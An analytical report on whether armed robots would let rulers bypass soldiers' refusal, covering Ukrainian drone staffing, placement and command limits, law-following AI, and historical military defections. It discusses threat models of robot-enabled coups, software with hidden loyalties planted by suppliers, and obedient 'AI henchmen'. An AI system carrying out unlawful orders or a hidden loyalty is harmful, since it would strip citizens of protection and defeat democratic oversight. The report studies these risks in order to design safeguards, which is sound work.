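Uncrewed weapons in Ukraine still take a lot of human work. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) says that ground robots there are mostly remote-controlled, so they do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. Richard Drake writes in RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* that most cheap drones in Ukraine have one operator each. He adds that several people usually run one system elsewhere, and that some older types need 150 to 200 people, including maintenance and targeting crews.

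Training all these operators has become an industry. Three Ukrainian charities have taught more than 250,000 people to fly, repair or counter uncrewed systems since 2022, according to *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026), an interview study for LSE IDEAS, a foreign-policy think tank in London. At one army centre the researchers visited, beginners spend five weeks on drones after 51 days of basic training. Interviewees commonly estimated that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. Many of them train pilots or sell drones, so they have reason to rate training highly. But Russia's government also seems to expect to need a lot of people, since it wants to have trained 1.5 million drone operators by 2030, more people than the United States has on active duty.

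The robots also need mechanics. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that Ukrainian brigades have workshops of ten to twelve people inside their drone battalions, who adapt new robots to local conditions, make spare parts and change radio frequencies when the Russians jam the old ones. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press for *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* that they had to modify practically every robot before using it, often by adding cameras and a satellite terminal. About 200 models are in circulation, and a manufacturer said that units found it harder to get permission for a spare battery than to buy a new robot. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes how soldiers walk several kilometres under threat of drone attack to fetch a robot of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade when it runs out of power or gets stuck in the mud.

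Some of this work exists only because Ukraine is fighting another army. A ruler using robots against his own citizens would have paved roads, charging points and a working phone network, and most of his opponents would have no jammers, so he would need fewer mechanics per robot than a Ukrainian brigade does. But until software can reliably tell a rioter from a bystander, a ruler who cares whom his robots kill will need many operators.

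The number of people a robot force needs depends heavily on how many robots one operator can handle. Suppose a force has a million robots in action at all times, and four operators share each control post so that someone is always on duty. With one robot per post, the force needs four million operators, so the ruler still needs an army. With ten robots per post, he needs 400,000. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, mentions a demonstration in which one person controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. At 200 robots per post, 20,000 operators would be enough, and one mechanic for every 100 robots would add another 10,000. A ruler could probably find 30,000 loyal people in a country of 340 million. The sceptics' case is therefore strong at today's ratios but weak at the ratio in that demonstration, though supervising drones on a test range is much easier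 than policing a city.

### Radio links, magnets and chips

A robot under remote control is useless without its link. Ukrainian crews usually drive ground robots over long distances through Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX. The connection often carries as little as 10 megabits a second, according to the Modern War Institute, and the poor picture makes the robots less effective. Russian jamming also cuts ordinary radio links. According to *Drone Wars*, an article in The Reset, a newsletter by the British politician Tom Tugendhat, only about 30% of Ukrainian drones get past Russian defences because of jamming. A newsletter is weak evidence for that figure, but soldiers on both sides have gone to great trouble to avoid radio.

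Controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable prevents jamming, but the cable limits the drone's range, and shrapnel can cut it. Both armies buy most of their cable from China. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, which has made it harder for Russian units to use these drones in large numbers.

The other way is to let the robot decide for itself. RAND points out that it then needs a powerful computer on board, which makes it more expensive and complicated. A ruler who gives up the link to the robot no longer depends on whoever runs the network, but he also can't call the robot off. He has to trust its software to handle situations that its developers may not have foreseen.

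A leader who relies on robots also depends on foreign suppliers. Chinese humanoids mostly run on chips and software from the American company Nvidia, and MERICS reports that one German and two Japanese companies supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots need for precise movement. China makes 90 to 98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors, and RUSI (2025) reported that it was limiting or closely examining Ukraine's purchases of them. American companies sold fewer than 500 humanoids in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity. At present, an American president who wanted a large humanoid force quickly would have to buy it from China.

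This is poor protection for citizens, though. A foreign government might supply a dictator in return for something it wanted, and he could stockpile parts beforehand.

Suppliers also have little power to stop a coup. If operators walk out, their robots stop receiving orders within minutes, while a walkout by network engineers may take hours to have an effect. Power cuts matter once the batteries run down. A strike by mechanics would weaken the force over weeks, and a shortage of magnets over months or years. The factory workers will have finished their part long before anyone gives an unlawful order, perhaps believing they were building robots for a foreign war. In a coup that takes three days, only refusal by the people running the robots at the time matters. The others become important if the ruler then has to keep a million machines working.

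A leader whose technicians refused to work might use his remaining robots to force them back. That could succeed with people who load batteries, but Gartzke's exception for knowledge work would cover programmers and probably skilled mechanics. Technicians might not refuse at all, because many people have willingly helped to repress others.

### Drones in the hands of rebels

Citizens might also get robots of their own. A radio-controlled attack drone can cost as little as $350, which many opposition movements could afford.

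In Myanmar, commercial drones helped the rebels at first. After the army seized power in February 2021, resistance groups learned to drop bombs from them. Three ethnic armies used them heavily in Operation 1027, an offensive they launched on 27 October 2023. The junta lost many outposts within weeks and, in August 2024, the headquarters of its north-eastern command in Lashio. In April 2024 the resistance also sent about 30 drones, by its own count, at military targets in the capital. The junta said it shot several down.

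The junta then adapted by buying many drones and jammers, largely from China, and it took back several towns during 2025. Drones were only part of the reason. The junta had fighter aircraft throughout, and Chinese pressure led one of the ethnic armies to hand Lashio back in April 2025. The junta had also begun to enforce conscription in February 2024, with a plan to call up about 60,000 people a year, but it was still short of soldiers even with its new machines.

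Mass production should favour governments over rebels. Ukraine had seven companies making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025 its forces were using more than 200,000 a month, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Ukraine did this with a state budget, foreign money and Chinese parts. A rebel army that relies on smugglers could not get nearly as many drones, and it would suffer far more than a government if a supplier stopped selling to it or doubled the price.

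But rebels don't have to match the government's number of drones if theirs can destroy robots that cost much more. Unitree's G1, one of the cheapest humanoids, sells for about €11,650. If only 30% of $350 drones hit their targets, rebels would spend about $1,200 per hit, roughly a tenth of the robot's price. Russian drones already cause most of Ukraine's ground robot losses. A government that lost 1% of a million robots each month would have to replace 120,000 a year, twice the forecast for world production of humanoids in 2026.

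The price advantage may not last, because governments are working on cheap defences such as interceptor drones and automatic gun turrets. The advantage also helps only people ready to fight a civil war. Drones do not make peaceful protest safer, and a government that fears them has an excuse for curfews and searches. Cheap drones could make a country very hard for a tyrant to govern and still leave most citizens worse off.

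### Whether AI could replace the remaining people

Those who fear robot forces expect AI to take over from the operators and mechanics too. Drake wants NATO armies to move in this direction. In the system he proposes, an operator would tell a group of drones to search an area or follow a target, software would handle the flying and coordination, and the operator would approve each attack. Some parts of such a system exist. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes a Ukrainian company, DevDroid, that has added software to its ground robots to help operators find enemy soldiers at longer range. The software makes operators' work easier but doesn't yet replace them.

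Repair looks harder to automate. Chinese humanoids struggle with tasks that take several steps or careful handling, such as assembling cables or inserting small parts, and MERICS notes that the robots in impressive videos are seldom acting on their own. Stanford's AI Index found that AI-powered robots still fail nine out of ten everyday tasks, according to Vision of Humanity. A robot with those limits cannot rebuild a muddy gearbox in a cellar. But robots have been improving quickly, and designers could make them easier to repair by using parts that another robot can swap.

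Ukraine's statistics provide a rough check on whether software is replacing the people who operate ground robots. If it were, missions should grow faster than the number of crews. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian forces carried out 7,500 ground robot missions in January 2026 and 14,000 in May, while the number of units using the robots rose from 117 to 230. That is about 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine builds its ground robots for the kill zone* gives just over 9,000 missions by 167 units in March, or about 54 each. Nearly all the growth seems to have come from more units using robots, with no sign that each unit was doing more.

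Units differ in size and many were new to the work, so the comparison could miss some real savings. The number of operators and mechanics per working robot would be better evidence, especially if it stayed well below one for months in a real operation. It would also be significant if armed robots could stay in position for weeks without the regular servicing that the Third Army Corps's machine-gun robot needed.

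Software will probably replace operators before mechanics, since operators mostly watch screens and give commands, which is easier to automate than repair work. Operators are also the people who would see what the robots were doing to a crowd. A ruler might therefore no longer need the people most likely to object, while still needing thousands of others to maintain the robots, most of whom would never see them used.

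## The case that voters would restrict where robots may be placed

Armed robots can put down a protest only if they can reach it. Voters who feared this could demand that the army keep the robots away from where people live, without having to work out who controlled their software or how many mechanics they needed. On this view, a democracy would limit where robots may be placed years before it owned enough of them to endanger it.

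Several writers each make part of this argument. Rogers (2014), in *Legal Judgment Day for the Rise of the Machines*, a student article in the Arizona Law Review, comes closest to making all of it. He warns that heads of state with mechanised armies would have little to fear from the public, and calls for a national movement and a coalition of Republicans and Democrats to pass a law before the weapons exist. But he wants Congress to ban the use of autonomous weapons altogether, whereas a placement limit would let the army keep them.

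### How it could happen

The scenario depends on the public seeing robots before there are enough of them to control the country. A government might need about a million robots to control the United States, and it would take years to fund them, build the factories and set up training grounds. During those years people would see robots at base gates, in parades and in news from foreign wars, and sooner or later one would shoot somebody by mistake.

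Politicians could then promise to ban armed robots from cities. Parents would have no reason to object, because the robots could still go to the front in place of their children. Many would object to a complete ban, which would put soldiers back in danger. Voters can also check for themselves whether the government keeps the promise, because anyone with a phone can film a robot outside a town hall. A promise about whose orders the software puts first would be harder for them to check, because nobody can tell that by looking at a robot.

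Distrust between the parties would help. Suppose a party thinks that its own candidate has a chance *p* of commanding the robots after the next election. It expects to gain *G* if its own president can use them at home, and to lose *L* if the other party's president can. It should support a limit when

(1 − p) × L > p × G.

If the loss would be four times the gain, the party should support a limit unless it is more than 80% sure of winning. Most parties in a competitive democracy are less sure than that. Forethought's report makes the more general point that powerful people who don't know which of them will get the chance to seize power all have a reason to make a seizure of power impossible.

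A party that holds the presidency knows who commands the robots, so for now its *p* is 1. The president can also veto a bill that restricts him, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override the veto. Lawmakers could delay the limit until after the next election, since neither side knows who will win it, or attach the limit to a defence budget that the president needs. A delayed start would leave the country unprotected for up to four years, but it may be the only version that both parties would vote for.

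Some influential groups would lose if robots replaced people. Soldiers and police officers would lose jobs, and their unions and veterans' associations would lose members. State governors command the National Guard unless the president takes it into federal service, and a president with enough robots would need the Guard and the governors' goodwill less. These groups can reach voters who ignore human-rights organisations. Rogers suggests stressing humanitarian concerns when addressing liberals, and the damage to military traditions and the risk of new military weaknesses when addressing conservatives. But the same groups may like some robots, and few police unions would object to sending a robot instead of an officer to approach a bomb.

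Finally, Congress could act while elections and human troops still matter. Rogers argues that limits become much harder to pass once an army has bought the weapons and built its plans around them.

His own examples show that governments have seldom acted that early. They restricted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and land mines only after someone had developed, manufactured and, in many cases, used them. He also expects arms makers to promise jobs in lawmakers' districts, as they do for other weapons.

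In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni made a similar prediction, that society would reject autonomous agents (software that acts on its own) unless they could be made credibly safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) concludes that this "has not borne out". The comparison is imperfect, because individuals adopt software when it is useful to them, while legislators have to vote for an army's weapons. But the failed prediction is a reason not to assume that unease about a technology will lead to a law.

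The most serious doubt is whether voters would act in time. A million robots would be hard to miss, but a coup needs far fewer. According to the notes to an interview with Tom Davidson by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, "maybe only 10,000 obedient military drones" could seize power. The figure is a guess based on history, but Ukraine planned to acquire more than twice as many ground robots in half a year, mostly for transport. There might therefore be enough military robots to threaten a capital city while voters were still getting used to them.

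### Limits on where soldiers may be are old

English politicians argued for most of the seventeenth century about whether the king could keep an army among his subjects in peacetime. In the Petition of Right of 1628, Parliament complained that Charles I had forced householders to lodge soldiers. In 1685 James II enlarged his army to about 20,000 men. He camped much of it in the summers on Hounslow Heath, just outside London, and many Londoners took the camp as a threat.

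After James fled, the Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep an army within the kingdom in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament gave that consent through the Mutiny Acts, usually for a year at a time. If an act lapsed, officers would have no clear legal power to court-martial deserters in peacetime, and the army might fall apart.

Parliament's threat worked because soldiers could desert. A robot force would not need a Mutiny Act. Parliament could still refuse to fund it, but this would have less effect, because soldiers expect wages every month and a robot the government has already bought needs only electricity and repairs. A legislature that wanted the same hold over robots would need something else that expires, such as a software licence that only it could renew.

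The quarrel continued after 1689. When a war with France ended in 1697, the writer John Trenchard and others campaigned against keeping the army that had fought it. By 1699 Parliament had cut the force from more than 80,000 men to 7,000 in England and 12,000 in Ireland. It also insisted on native-born soldiers, so William III had to send home his Dutch guards, whom members of Parliament suspected of being loyal to him personally. The army grew again when a new war with France began in 1702.

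Americans inherited these suspicions, which grew stronger after British troops occupied Boston in 1768. The US Constitution lets Congress fund an army for no more than two years at a time. The Third Amendment, ratified in 1791, forbids the government to house soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent, or in wartime except as the law prescribes. Since 1865, federal law has made it a crime to bring "troops or armed men" to a polling place unless they are needed to repel armed enemies of the United States.

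These precedents show that a legislature can keep soldiers out of particular places, and that such rules can last for centuries. They are weaker evidence that voters would act early, because England's limits came after kings had abused their armies, and from a Parliament that few people could vote for. The Third Amendment is a better example of foresight. Congress proposed it in 1789, when the new federal army had fewer than a thousand men, although its drafters remembered what a British army had done.

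None of this would clearly cover a robot, which is neither a "soldier" nor an "armed man" in the ordinary meaning of the words. In 1982 a federal appeals court applied the Third Amendment to the National Guard, after New York had housed Guard members in the staff quarters of striking prison officers. But those Guard members were people living in the quarters, and a court might well decide that a robot kept in a garage does not live there. Legislators would therefore need to write new rules that name the machines.

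### Limits on place and number

A law could restrict where the robots are, how many there are, who commands them, or which orders they carry out. Each restriction would make a different part of a coup harder.

The loosest limit would keep armed robots on military bases, where they could guard fences and warehouses. A rule could also allow them along the borders, but then it would matter how the rule defined a border. US immigration rules treat land within 100 miles of any border or coast as close enough for some searches, and about two thirds of Americans live there. The strictest version would allow armed robots only abroad. Even then, the army would have to build, store and test them at home unless it kept a foreign base for the purpose.

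Forethought's report suggests restricting what robots may attack rather than where they may be placed. Fully autonomous weapons could operate at home against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems, but could never fire on the country's own citizens. Only the human army would deal with a rebellion. Davidson and his co-authors call this idea more speculative than their others, and they want many independent teams to test it for dangerous edge cases. One obvious case is a leader describing protesters as foreign agents, as leaders often do.

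According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei considers AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda illegitimate against a democracy's own people but acceptable against hostile autocracies. He would support new laws to protect civil liberties, or even a constitutional amendment. He draws a less firm line on autonomous weapons.

A cap on the total number of robots that is low enough to prevent a coup may be too low for fighting a war. If 10,000 obedient drones can seize a capital, a cap of 5,000 might be safe, but an army that fights with robots could lose that many in weeks. A cap on the number of armed robots inside the country at any time would be easier to accept, because the army could still send any number to the front. The government would have to keep an inventory with serial numbers, and inspectors would have to count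 the robots.

Governments have managed such counts before. Under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, NATO and the Soviet bloc could each keep up to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, with lower limits for particular zones, and each side let the other's inspectors into its bases. Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. Tanks are also easier to count than drones that fit into a suitcase, and a tank factory can't easily pass for something else. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want officials to watch any factory that could quickly and quietly switch to making military robots.

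### Limits on command

Forethought's report describes two designs for preventing one person from controlling too many autonomous weapons. In the first, the army keeps its present hierarchy, and each junior officer commands a small group of robots. A general can move a large force only through those officers. If no officer had more than 100 robots, a plotter who needed 10,000 would have to win over at least 100 officers, any of whom might report him.

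In the second design, a large group of robots acts together, but several people have to approve its orders, and bigger changes of objective need more approvals. A court could also veto an unlawful order. This suits a fast war better, because the robots don't have to wait for 100 officers to pass on each instruction. Since a president could dismiss officials who refused, the law could require approval from people he cannot dismiss, such as a judge, the governor of the state concerned and the leader of the opposition in Congress. The law could require this only for operations at home, to avoid slowing down a foreign war.

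The report also recommends buying military robots from several suppliers, in case one has hidden a loyalty to somebody in its software. The suppliers would have to use AI from different developers, or one developer could still corrupt all the robots. But if Davidson is right that a tenth of the robots could carry out a coup while the rest stood by, a supplier with a third of the contracts would still be dangerous unless the other robots or human troops had orders to resist.

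Davidson and his co-authors suggest a remote, human-controlled off-switch as a last resort. It should be hard-wired so that it doesn't depend on the robot's AI understanding the situation. But the switch also gives power to whoever holds it. A president could use it to disable robots that were defending the legislature, and a foreign enemy would try hard to steal it.

### Robots that refuse unlawful orders

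With the last kind of limit, machines could partly replace the soldier who refuses an order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should be loyal to their superiors only within the law and should refuse illegal orders. It calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". The paper is mainly about AI that does office work as well as a human expert, but it also covers systems that steer military drones or give orders to soldiers.

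They argue that punishment after the event restrains officials partly because officials fear prison, and an AI henchman has no fear for itself. The state would therefore have to prevent illegal acts. An agency would test each AI system on how reliably it follows the law, and the government could deploy only systems that reached a minimum score. Congress could add a physical check by requiring government AI to run on chips that work only with certified systems.

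Earlier writers on law and robots mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that today's AI can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. For unclear cases, they consider having the AI predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to exclude some ways of influencing the result, such as bribing the judge or asking the president for a pardon.

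Their proposal has an unsolved problem that matters especially for a robot force. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department, and many of these questions never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require robots to reject the president's interpretation. If it could not, a president might get robots to treat an order as lawful simply by having a lawyer write a memo.

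If the robots followed the courts instead, a single district judge might be able to change the behaviour of every government AI system in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest having panels of randomly chosen judges settle such disputes first.

Scholars who met at Cambridge in 2025 to discuss the idea raised more difficulties, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Designers would have to decide how strictly the system obeys, and whether it follows a law's exact words or its purpose. Developers might also learn to do well on a test without making the system more lawful. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on human ideas, such as intent, that are hard to apply to machines.

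A placement limit would avoid much of this because it is far easier to program. The robot would only have to detect its location and switch off its weapon inside a prohibited area, without interpreting constitutional law. However, false satellite signals could give it the wrong location, and its owner could remove the restriction. For years DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, blocked its drones from flying in restricted areas such as those around airports, but in January 2025 it announced that American users would get warnings instead.

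### A rule for cities in peacetime

A simple placement law might ban anyone from keeping or operating an armed robot within 50 kilometres of a city of more than 100,000 people in peacetime. Elsewhere in the country, it might require the army to store its armed robots in registered depots, with the batteries and ammunition locked in separate buildings, except during announced exercises.

The aim is to give people warning. The time between an unlawful order and the arrival of the robots is roughly

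T = P + d / v,

where *P* is the time needed to prepare them, *d* the distance and *v* their speed. If the robots are ready to go, a ground robot that drives at 10 kilometres an hour needs five hours to cover the 50 kilometres. On a lorry at 80 kilometres an hour it needs less than 40 minutes, and a drone that flies at 150 needs 20.

Distance alone is therefore poor protection against drones. To give a city 12 hours' warning through distance alone, the army would have to keep its drones 1,800 kilometres away, almost as far as Washington is from Dallas. If the batteries and weapons are stored separately and a crew needs 12 hours to fit them, the city gets the same warning with the depot 50 kilometres away. Most of the protection would come from the law's storage rule, even though the rule about cities would win the votes. The storage rule will also need updating, because robots that could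 load one another might cut the 12 hours to one.

A twelve-hour delay would not stop a determined president, but it would make a quick surprise coup much harder. Legislators could meet in public, and human units could find out what other units thought before the plotters convinced them that the coup had already succeeded.

That only works if someone outside the president's control notices. The law could let inspectors who report to both parties in Congress enter depots without notice, put seals on the ammunition stores and read the robots' location records. Governors could send their own officials. The army would object that an enemy might steal a live map of its robots, so the inspectors might get the records a day late and rely on the seals for an immediate alarm. The companies that supply the AI are less suited to the job, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government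 deployment of AI* describes them as badly placed to police how governments use their products. Any resident could report a robot once it was in a city.

Even with good inspectors, a leader could get round the law. Small drones are the hardest to control because they are quick to launch and easy to hide. A few thousand would fit into ordinary shipping containers, and a container of drones inside the 50-kilometre zone would look like any other. Inspectors would have to track each drone from the factory, which is possible for a few thousand expensive machines but much harder for millions of cheap ones.

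A leader might also use robots that were never military. Suppose a city has 20,000 humanoids that deliver parcels and clean offices. Someone could use a software update to make them block streets or pick up rifles, and they would already be inside the zone. Today's humanoids could do little of this, but ones that could replace soldiers would probably also be good at civilian jobs. Forethought's report recommends similar safeguards for any group of robots that somebody could quickly turn into a force. This might mean that no single person could update all of them and that different companies ran them. Such safeguards would extend a rule about the army to much of the economy, and the affected businesses would fight them.

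Emergencies are a third way around the rule. If a rule applies only in peacetime, someone must decide when peace has ended, and if that person is the president, the rule binds him only as long as he likes. American law already has this weakness, because the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of federal troops as police but the Insurrection Act lets the president make exceptions. Legislators often respond with a time limit, such as ending an exception after 72 hours unless Congress votes to extend it, but a coup may be over by then. It would be safer to require consent before the robots leave the depot, as the Bill of Rights of 1689 required Parliament's consent for an army. The drawback is that a real attack might come when nobody could give consent.

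If the law covers only the armed forces, the easiest way for a leader to evade it might be to call the robots police equipment and give them to a federal police agency. A federal judge made a similar distinction in 2015, when a family in Henderson, Nevada, sued under the Third Amendment because police had taken over their house to watch a neighbour. The judge ruled that police officers are not soldiers. A better law would define an armed robot by what it can do, whoever owns it, though this would also stop city police from buying armed robots that some residents might want. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, urges politicians to act before autonomous armed robots reach the police, because "wartime tools used abroad often find their way home".

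### Who the limits would protect

All of this assumes a working democracy, in which opposition parties can win elections, inspectors can publish what they find, and courts can rule against the government. A country is most likely to pass a good placement law while it has all three, which is also when it needs the law least. If a leader weakens them one at a time, the law may still exist after the people who could enforce it have gone.

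Citizens of autocracies would gain very little from such restrictions. Davidson and his co-authors analyse safeguards only for democracies, though they think many of the principles apply more widely. An autocrat might adopt a few of these safeguards for his own safety, such as dividing command so that no general could turn the robots on him. He would have no reason to keep the robots out of his cities, since his own citizens are the people he most needs to control. Democracies could refuse to sell him robots, but he might buy them from China, which makes most of the world's humanoids.

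A rule that allowed armed robots only abroad would also move the danger to people who cannot vote on the rule. Voters who had made their own streets safe might pay less attention to what the robots did in an occupied city, particularly if none of their soldiers were dying there.

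## Whether soldiers' refusal has protected citizens

If soldiers nearly always obey, or refuse only when a government is already falling, replacing them with robots that always obey would take little protection away from citizens.

### Uprisings since 1900

The best-known data come from the American political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth. Their *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. It counts a campaign as a success if the campaign reached its goal within two years of ending and clearly contributed to the result. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) extends the count to 2019, with a limit of one year from the campaign's peak.

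| Campaigns | Nonviolent ones that succeeded | Violent ones that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 323 campaigns, 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 565 campaigns that began and ended in 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Campaigns since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth attributes the recent fall mainly to changes in the movements. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010, and organisers now rely heavily on demonstrations and neglect strikes. Governments may also have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. Harvard's Ash Center gives a much gloomier figure in *Nonviolent Action Lab*, saying that about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010 have been defeated, but it does not explain how it counted.

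Stephan and Chenoweth also recorded whether the security forces defected, which they defined as a large-scale breakdown in carrying out orders. In nonviolent campaigns, defection multiplied the odds of success by about 46. For example, if a campaign would win once for every two losses without defections, it would win about 23 times for every loss with them, and its chance of success would rise from 33% to 96%. For violent campaigns, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

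However, security forces defected in only 52% of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded. Some of the others won because civil servants and other civilians stopped supporting the government, while the security forces stayed loyal. Stephan and Chenoweth think this happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

### What critics say about the data

Most critics attack the comparison between peaceful and armed campaigns. Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, objects that the researchers counted many movements as nonviolent even though people in them rioted or fought back. After adding cases that the dataset had missed, some from the nineteenth century, he put the success rate of nonviolent campaigns at 48%.

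Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the main analysis from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book and found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn its main result. Such failures are easy to miss, because an armed revolt gets attention even when it fails, while few people outside the country may hear of a strike that the police break up in a week. Dworschak cites a count of 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded.

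The dispute sharpened in 2026. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, concluded that the book had misreported some results and that its data give no clear basis for preferring peaceful methods. They add that their findings are not evidence that peaceful methods backfire. In August, Chenoweth and Stephan described the evidence as "surprisingly strong" in the title of a working paper, which Chenoweth lists in *Data Projects*.

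The effect of defection matters more to the question of military robots than the choice between peaceful and armed resistance does, and the failed movements missing from the data distort the two findings differently. A movement that the police crushed in its first week probably saw no large-scale defections. Adding such movements to the data would make defections look even more important to success, but also rarer.

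The more serious problem is that soldiers may defect because the government is already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data do not record the order of events and so cannot establish cause. In a 2020 study of defection, Dworschak stressed that soldiers try to join the side they expect to win. Large crowds could both frighten the government and persuade the soldiers. According to the reading notes in Levine's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns in the 2011 book produced defections.

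A made-up example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose there are 50 strong campaigns that win 80% of the time and 50 weak ones that win 20% of the time, whatever the soldiers do. Soldiers defect in 70% of the strong campaigns and 10% of the weak ones. On average, campaigns with defections then win 29 times out of 40, and those without win 21 times out of 60. Defection appears to multiply the odds of success by almost five, even though it has no effect in this example.

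That is about the size of the effect that Stephan and Chenoweth found across all campaigns that governments met with violence, where defections multiplied the odds by 4.4. A factor of 46 is much harder to produce this way. So refusal probably does help peaceful movements, but nobody can tell from these figures by how much. Individual cases are more useful, because they show what the troops did before anyone knew who would win.

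### Leipzig, Tunis and Seoul

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched around the centre of Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. Erich Honecker, the party leader, had told officials to prevent further protests, and they had about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen ready. Helmut Hackenberg, who was running the party in the district, telephoned Berlin to ask what to do. Honecker's deputy, Egon Krenz, promised to call back but hadn't called by the time the crowd approached the main cordon. Hackenberg then told his forces to act only in self-defence.

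Nobody gave an order to shoot that evening, so nobody on the street disobeyed one. The crowd was larger than the authorities had prepared for, some of the militiamen had not reported for duty, and three local party secretaries had joined a public appeal for calm. The Soviet troops in the country stayed in their barracks. Doubts about whether the men would obey may have contributed to Hackenberg's decision, but so did the lack of any instruction from his superiors.

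In Tunisia, the police shot protesters in December 2010 and January 2011. President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali then sent the army into the cities, where soldiers guarded buildings and sometimes stood between the crowds and the police. Many Tunisians believed that General Rachid Ammar, the army's chief of staff, had refused an order to fire. No proof of such an order has emerged, and a blogger later claimed that he had invented the story. Ben Ali had kept the army small and poorly funded while favouring the police, so its officers had little reason to save him. On 14 January the commander of an elite police unit detained some of Ben Ali's relatives at the airport, and Ben Ali fled the same day. A national commission later counted 338 deaths in the uprising, so the army's restraint was not enough to protect people from the police.

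The evidence of refusal is better in South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the evening of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which could overturn his decree. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Kwak did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he had received a similar order from his own commander and had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Yoon denied ordering anybody to remove lawmakers.

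The 190 lawmakers who reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office the following April, credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

In May 1980, by contrast, South Korean paratroopers killed well over a hundred people in the city of Gwangju while putting down an uprising against military rule. South Korea later tried and convicted the generals responsible, and every officer in 2024 had grown up knowing about Gwangju. Officers also knew that the Assembly was on live television and that they might have to answer for their actions in court within months.

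### Beijing, Cairo and Tehran

In 1989 the Chinese government faced refusal within its army and overcame it. On 18 May, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, received an oral order to lead his troops into Beijing, where students had occupied Tiananmen Square. He refused to lead them. The authorities arrested him, and a court-martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. Other troops set out for the centre on the night of 19 May, most without orders to shoot. Crowds surrounded their lorries, gave the soldiers food and argued with them, and the troops withdrew to the outskirts after a few days.

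China's leaders spent the next two weeks assembling a force that would obey. They brought in units from military regions across the country. Many of the soldiers had never been to Beijing and had no friends there. Officers kept them away from newspapers and ordinary people, and had them study the party's claim that a small group of conspirators was behind the protests. Senior commanders had to declare their support.

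On the night of 3 June, the leadership ordered the army to clear the square by morning and allowed it to use any means necessary. The 38th Group Army advanced from the west under a new commander, and its troops did some of the worst killing, although popular accounts often say that the 27th had replaced it because it was unreliable. Other units hung back, including the 28th Group Army, which stopped in a crowd, where many of its soldiers abandoned their vehicles. One division commander apparently stayed outside the city by pretending that his radio had failed. Because officers had isolated the men, these units' doubts probably did not spread far, and the army still had more than enough willing troops, who killed hundreds of people and possibly thousands.

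Egypt's armed forces spared protesters in Cairo in 2011 but helped to kill others there in 2013. On 31 January 2011, while hundreds of thousands of people protested against President Hosni Mubarak, the generals announced that they would not use force against the people, and Mubarak fell on 11 February. In July 2013 the generals overthrew his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood. Morsi's supporters camped in two squares, and on 14 August the new government ordered the police to clear the squares. Riot police and special units opened fire while soldiers blocked the approaches. Human Rights Watch documented 817 deaths in Rabaa Square alone and thought the true number was probably above 1,000.

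Egypt had conscripts in both the army and the riot police throughout, but the officers' interests changed. In 2011 they could drop Mubarak and keep their own power, but in 2013 they were defending a government they had just installed. Many Egyptians also feared the Brotherhood, and state media called the protesters terrorists, so a policeman who fired could expect much of the public to approve.

Iran's protests began in the markets of Tehran in late December 2025, after the currency collapsed, and spread across the country. The authorities cut off the internet on 8 January 2026, and that night and the next, the Revolutionary Guards, their Basij militia and the police shot and killed protesters in many cities. According to press accounts citing unnamed officials, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, had ordered the security council to crush the protests by any means. No large unit is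 known to have refused orders. The government acknowledged about 3,100 deaths, while the rights group HRANA counted about 7,000.

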